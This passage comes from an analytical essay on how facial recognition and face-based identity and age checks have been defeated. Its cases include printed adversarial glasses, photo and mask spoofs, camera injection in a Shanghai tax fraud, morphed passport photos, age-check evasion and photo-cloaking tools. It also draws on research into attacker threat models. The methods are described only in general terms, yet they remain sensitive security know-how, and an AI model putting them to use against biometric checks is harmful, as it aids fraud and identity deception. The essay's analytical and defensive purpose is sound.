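On the three newer models and Face++, the gains range from 24 to 58 percentage points. The attacks computed their changes without using any of these four systems, so the improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones. But the standard attack still fails more than half the time on two of the newer models, and a person who posts 20 pictures needs it to succeed on nearly all of them.

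The remedy also leaves the 2021 objection unanswered. All the recognisers in the table already existed when the researchers computed the alterations, so the results do not show how the pictures would fare against a model from 2030. Adding a newer model to the calculation narrowed the remaining gap between whole and aligned pictures, but the calculation cannot include models that do not exist yet.

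A searcher may not even need a copy of the tool to train against it. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained recognition models on faces altered with their own method, to make the models harder to fool. The best result they report is 46.3% higher accuracy on pictures altered with DiffPrivate, one of the 13 methods in the re-evaluation, although the training data included no DiffPrivate pictures. Parlayıcı and colleagues report no test of their remedy against a model trained this way.

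## What the cases have in common and why new uses brought new attacks

People who alter their online photographs to escape a face search and a gang that sells false tax invoices have very different aims, but both exploited something the system's operator had taken for granted. The table compares the nine groups of cases. In it, "tests" marks demonstrations rather than crimes, and there may be older warnings and uses than those listed.

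| Case | Gain | Who attacked | Assumption that failed | Earliest known warning | Earliest known use | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses and patches | Passing as somebody else, or going unrecognised | Researchers | A face in plain view gives the right template | 2014 for image files, 2016 for worn objects | Tests, 2020 | Liveness checks, hidden scores |
| Photographs, masks, sleeping owners | Parcels, purchases, an unlocked phone | Pupils, security firms | A matching face is live and willing | 2001 | Tests, about 2008 | Depth and infrared sensors |
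| Shanghai tax platform | False tax invoices | A fraud group | The phone's camera took the picture | 2001 | Crime, 2018 | Checks on the phone and camera |
| Morphed passports | A genuine passport for a second person | Activists, paying travellers | The photograph shows only the applicant | 2014 | 2013 as a printed overlay, 2018 in a genuine passport | An official or registered photographer takes the picture |
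| Remote account opening | 47 accounts at one bank | Fraudsters | The applicant's two pictures are unaltered | 2002 | Crime, 2025 | Proposed: reading the document's chip, injection checks |
| Door terminals and laptops | An open door, a colleague's log-in | Security researchers | Devices, messages and records are what they seem | 2001 | Tests, 2020 | Patches, isolated networks, protected templates |
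| Age checks | Entry to adult services | Children, and adults guarding their privacy | The face belongs to the person asking | 2001 for false faces | 2025 | Better liveness checks, account history |
| Covered faces | Going unrecognised | Protesters, wanted people, home buyers | People show their faces | 2002 | 2019 | Software that copes with masks, orders to uncover |
| Altered online photographs | Staying out of face searches | People who post pictures | A posted picture has its owner's template | 2020 | 2020 | Retrained or newer models |

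In six of the nine rows, the recognition or age model produced a reasonable result for the picture it received. The parcel locker's matcher correctly matched the photograph to the customer, and the age estimator correctly classified the game character as looking like a grown man. The operators wrongly concluded from such results that a person was present, that the camera had taken the picture, or that the face belonged to the person making the request. The model itself failed only against the computed patterns, the covered faces and the altered online photographs.

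### How specific a warning has to be

The IBM group anticipated nearly all of these attacks in the diagram of attack points it published in 2001 and 2002, but only in general terms. A diagram that general will cover almost any later attack, and it gives a test laboratory little to work from. For example, the channel behind the camera is a single point on the diagram. Biometric Update reports that Chris Allgrove now divides attacks on that channel into six kinds, from software that imitates a camera to interference with an app's own functions.

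A more useful standard is whether somebody could have built a test from the warning. The warning about morphed photographs meets that standard. *The Magic Passport* described the fraud in 2014, four years before an activist obtained a passport with a blended photograph, and Germany still let applicants bring their own printed photos until 2025.

It is less clear whether the Shanghai fraud should have been anticipated. The point of attack had been in print for 17 years when the group started in 2018, but the Tencent researchers did not demonstrate a replaced phone camera until 2019. The slow response afterwards is harder to excuse. Europe's specification for testing injection attacks appeared in November 2024, almost four years after prosecutors announced the case.

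Other attacks were already known in detail, but products lacked defenses against them or were not tested against them. Bkav had fooled laptops with flat pictures around 2008, yet the parcel lockers of 2019 could not measure depth. NIST tested age estimation on people who were not trying to look older, so an algorithm could score well without being tested against someone holding up a picture of an adult.

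A few attacks seem to have been new when security researchers tried them, such as the code that carried a database command into a door terminal and the glasses that relaxed a phone's attention check on its sleeping owner. Even these combined familiar parts. Hiding database commands in ordinary text, for example, was an old trick.

### The rules researchers set for the attacker

Researchers who study attacks on recognition models have often used a narrow definition of an attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that shared much the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture *x*, whose correct label is *y*, and looks for the change *δ* that does the most damage within a size limit *ε*:

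maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

Many of the papers justified the limit by saying that the change had to be hard to see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need the change to be invisible, and could not find a convincing example.

Most attackers have more freedom than the standard rules allow. A thief with a stolen phone can show it anything he likes. Someone on a banned list who has to walk past a guard can wear any disguise that the guard won't recognize as a disguise. A morphed passport photograph has to look genuine to an official, but the official has no unaltered original to compare it with. Altered online photographs come closer to the standard rules, because the people who post them want the change to be hard to see, but the first tools for making them appeared only in 2020.

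Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that an intruder would choose printed glasses. At a guarded entrance, a good prosthetic disguise would work better, since the guard might compare the intruder's face with the picture the system returned. The objection is fair if a guard makes that comparison. If nobody does, glasses might work, but the intruder also has less need to be subtle.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes a simple check on any defence, the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an error. In face recognition, this attacker is called a zero-effort impostor, and his chance of success is the false match rate. A defence that makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures makes this attack more likely to succeed. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a model hardened against attack was a better choice than an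 ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure applies only to those models and that attack, but an airport where one traveller in 10,000 carries a morphed passport photo could accept only a much smaller loss of ordinary accuracy.

The paper's rules assume that the attacker succeeds by making the model give a wrong label. If he has an easier way, the authors warn, the game may leave out something important. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* gives a definition that helps show what can go missing. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) measures risk as

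risk = average over (x, y) of the largest loss(f(x′), y), for x′ in N(x)

Here f is the model and N(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can put in place of x. An adversary is unforeseen if he can use every input the defender assumed and others besides. That fits the Shanghai fraud reasonably well, because the attackers could submit any video they liked, but it doesn't fit an intruder who writes his own template into a colleague's record. The camera's picture of him is unaltered and the model computes the right template from it, so the defender would not find the attack by considering a larger set of inputs.

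### What criminals and companies do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The public AI Incident Database then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then turned to phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In one month, a commercial detector that compares pages by their appearance had given uncertain results for 9,174 of them. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of those to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The makers of these pages had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or had restyled or omitted the company's name, none of which requires access to the detector.

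In known cases of face fraud, criminals used advanced software to produce convincing faces, but apparently not to calculate a pattern that would fool a particular recogniser. The Shanghai group animated photographs, and the Amsterdam fraudster blended them.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence can prove, because a calculated change and a lucky guess may look alike. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

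In a review of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, 63% used image data, but only 20% included experiments on a real system. According to the review's slides, three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the attacker's labour. The 22 cents that Sharif and colleagues spent on printing a pair of eyeglass frames likewise leaves out the expertise needed to compute the pattern.

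In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, and the answers show how often companies give outsiders the access that these attacks require. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share who said that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model, was 34.6%.

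Eight of the 11 black-box attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Companies mostly allowed no queries, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. The forehead patch took at least 10,000 queries to compute, so an attacker would need either one of the few services that allow that many or a surrogate model.

The respondents worked in many industries, so the percentages are not estimates for face recognition. They could also report only the access they knew about. A developer of the Shanghai tax platform, for example, would presumably have answered that outsiders could not replace the camera. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no measurable relationship with the access they gave outsiders, which suggests that training engineers will not be enough if business needs determine the design.

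*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, found that attacks on models did occur, but less often than ordinary security incidents. Respondents who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because their application or its setting made it infeasible. That judgement can be sound at first but become wrong when the product is used in a new setting. For example, the risk of someone holding a photograph up to the camera is small when a guard is present, but becomes serious when customers use the system at home.

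Many companies may never have made the judgement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the means to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, contrasted more than 2,300 research papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that Boenisch and colleagues blamed low awareness on developers putting a working product first. These findings help explain why companies neglected attacks on models, but they explain less about replaced cameras and copied passwords, which belong to ordinary computer security.

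### Early warnings and missing records

Researchers can answer that unrealistic experiments still gave useful warnings. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, used a dissenting note in their paper to defend work on small changes as basic research that might later matter for security. Two years later, Fawkes put such changes to practical use, though its users wanted privacy rather than money.

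An early warning can still give the wrong idea of how large a danger is. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that many tests of these privacy tools gave recognition models pictures in a form that a deployed system would never process.

The lack of recorded crimes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack enters the record only if somebody notices it and reports it. Suppose criminals carry out two kinds of attack 1,000 times each. Victims notice half of the first kind and 2% of the second, and report a fifth of what they notice:

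1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 reports

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4 reports

The first kind, such as wearing a motorcycle helmet in a sales office, would appear 25 times as common as the second, which includes good morphs and successful evasions of a watchlist.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* combines earlier reports with new ones but contains only 32 AI security incidents. Published accounts often omit details of the company and the application, so the attackers' goals are hard to work out. Many of the incidents resulted from a failure to follow established good practice, although such incidents may also be the easiest to recognise.

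Criminals have no need to compute patterns while a photograph or a face swap works. This is a better reason than the missing records to doubt that they have been doing so in secret, though it will weaken if suppliers block these easier methods.

### Why the attacks changed

The prize has grown in some uses. Beating a face check can now yield a bank account or a certificate that many organisations accept, and some travellers reportedly paid thousands of euros for a morphed passport. Roughly, an attack is worth trying if

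chance of success × value of the prize > cost of trying

where the cost includes the risk of punishment. But the prize alone cannot explain the parcel lockers or the age checks. A teenager gains little from entering an adult site. He tries because a game character costs him a few seconds and nobody will arrest him.

A change in who owns the camera fits the Shanghai fraud, remote account opening and the age checks much better. It also explains the long delay after the 2001 warning, since remote checks on customers' own phones came years later. The morphed passports don't fit as well, because the state owns the camera at the gate, but the applicant controlled the enrolment picture, which gave him a similar advantage.

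Owning the camera matters only if the owner wants to deceive the system, as some users of age checks do. Face search also gave people who had never asked to be in a database a reason to want the system to be wrong, and facial recognition in sales offices did the same for buyers who stood to lose a discount. This change in what users want explains less about bank fraud, because banks have always had to expect impostors.

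Companies have also moved decisions onto users' devices to protect privacy and reduce costs, as with Discord's age estimates and the Android kits. The server then has to accept results from a phone that the attacker may control.

The attacker may also get the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. A white-box attack is more realistic against such apps than against a company's server. But the Shanghai attack did not require the system to trust the device, since a server that examined every frame would have received the same false video.

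Defences may also redirect attackers. In the clearest sequence, researchers attacked Windows Hello with a paper printout, then a substitute camera, then altered records, changing methods after Microsoft had made the previous one harder. But researchers have a professional reason to look for something new. The rise in VPN downloads after Britain began enforcing age checks is better evidence of redirection among ordinary users. To show that liveness checks drove fraudsters to injection attacks, a bank would have to count both injection attempts and the attacks that liveness checks are meant to stop, before and after it introduced the checks. Most banks cannot, because they only recently began looking for injection.

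Some cases fit none of these explanations. Hive Box owned the camera on its lockers, the pupils stood to gain only a parcel, and no earlier defence had pushed them towards using photographs. The company had released a test feature without a depth check. The door terminal that accepted database commands had an ordinary programming error. Facial recognition did not lead protesters to start wearing masks, since Germany had already banned disguises at demonstrations in 1985. No known crime has involved the printed glasses, so there is none to explain.

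### Fifty tries at two per cent

Online checks also allow more attempts than a guarded gate. Suppose a check accepts 2% of attacks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A limit of five attempts, like the one Face ID sets before it requires a passcode, would reduce the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. But a fraudster with ten stolen identities could make five attempts with each, and so would again have 50 attempts.

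Real attempts are seldom independent. The 2% could mean that every fake has a 2% chance on each attempt, or that the check always misses one kind of fake in 50 and always catches the others. In the second case, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen kind 50 times still has only a 2% chance of getting in, but one who tries all 50 kinds is certain to get in and can then use the successful kind every time.

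Attackers also learn from their failures. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned a score for each attempt. Four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. A person working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. An attack that uses few attempts can therefore still take a lot of work, and a limit on attempts will not stop a patient, skilled attacker.

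Vague refusals make it harder for attackers to learn what stopped them. A spammer blocked by Facebook usually cannot tell which of four layers of defence caught him, and the same post may get different responses. A bank could likewise refuse applicants without revealing whether they had failed the face match or the liveness check, but this would also make it harder for honest applicants to correct a bad picture.

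A bank can also connect attempts that look separate. The Amsterdam fraudster blended his own face into pictures for accounts in many names, so a search for similar faces among new customers might have exposed him. But that would have required an identification search on every honest applicant, and such searches produce false matches and reduce privacy.

### Finding the next kind of attack

A red team can combine attack steps that laboratories usually test separately. Apruzzese and colleagues note that red-team exercises on machine-learning systems often succeed through weaknesses unrelated to the model. Most of the facial recognition cases also involved such weaknesses. But a red team shows only that an attack is possible, not how often it would work, and the client may exclude the vulnerable part of the system from the test.

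Professionals may also fail to think like the people who will use the product. Fourth-graders opened the parcel lockers, and video game players got past Discord's age check. Before launching an age check, a supplier could invite teenagers, with their parents' consent, to try to get past it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws and would reach a wider group.

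Incident databases are useful only if they correctly record how an attack worked, and AVID's entry for the Shanghai fraud did not. An entry should at least state where the false data entered the system, which checks accepted it, and how someone discovered the attack. Reports of failed attempts would also help, because they may reveal a new method before it succeeds. Even a carefully kept database will underrepresent attacks that victims seldom notice.

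Staged deployment means releasing a system to a few users, or where little is at stake, before extending its use. Hive Box was still testing its feature when the pupils defeated it. Users beat Discord's British checks with the game-character trick months before the planned worldwide launch.

A trial with no detected attacks is weak evidence that attacks will be rare after release, though. If none of 1,000 sessions contains an attack, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 attacks a day at a bank with a million daily log-ins. Even this estimate holds only if the bank detects every attack and criminals target a trial where there is little to steal. The operator must also be able to withdraw the system after release. It can switch off a locker's camera overnight, but a passport remains valid for years.

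Testing on unseen attacks addresses a different problem, which is that developers tune a defence to the tests they expect. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models that recognise everyday objects to resist various attacks. They then tested them on six attacks meant to be absent from training, including calculated patterns that look like fog or snow. For each attack, they computed

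score = 100 × Σ accuracy under the attack / Σ best accuracy after training against that attack

The sums cover six attack strengths. A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained specifically for that attack. The table shows results for the most common kind of training, which limits how much the attacker can change each pixel.

| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on the six other attacks |
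|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the models' score on unfamiliar attacks, so Kang and colleagues are too pessimistic in saying that existing defences provide little protection against them. Stronger training raised the score on the familiar attack but lowered it on the others. A supplier could present this as progress by publishing only the score for the familiar attack.

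Face laboratories can apply the same idea by keeping entire types of fake secret, as NIST does with some of its false faces and morphs. However, Kang and colleagues' attacks all change the pixels of a picture, and NIST's undisclosed fakes are also pictures, so tests of this sort cannot reveal that a terminal reads commands through its camera or that a server accepts a forged age result. To find such flaws, testers would have to keep the point of entry secret as well as the fake, and tell the supplier afterwards whether any part of the system had detected the attack.
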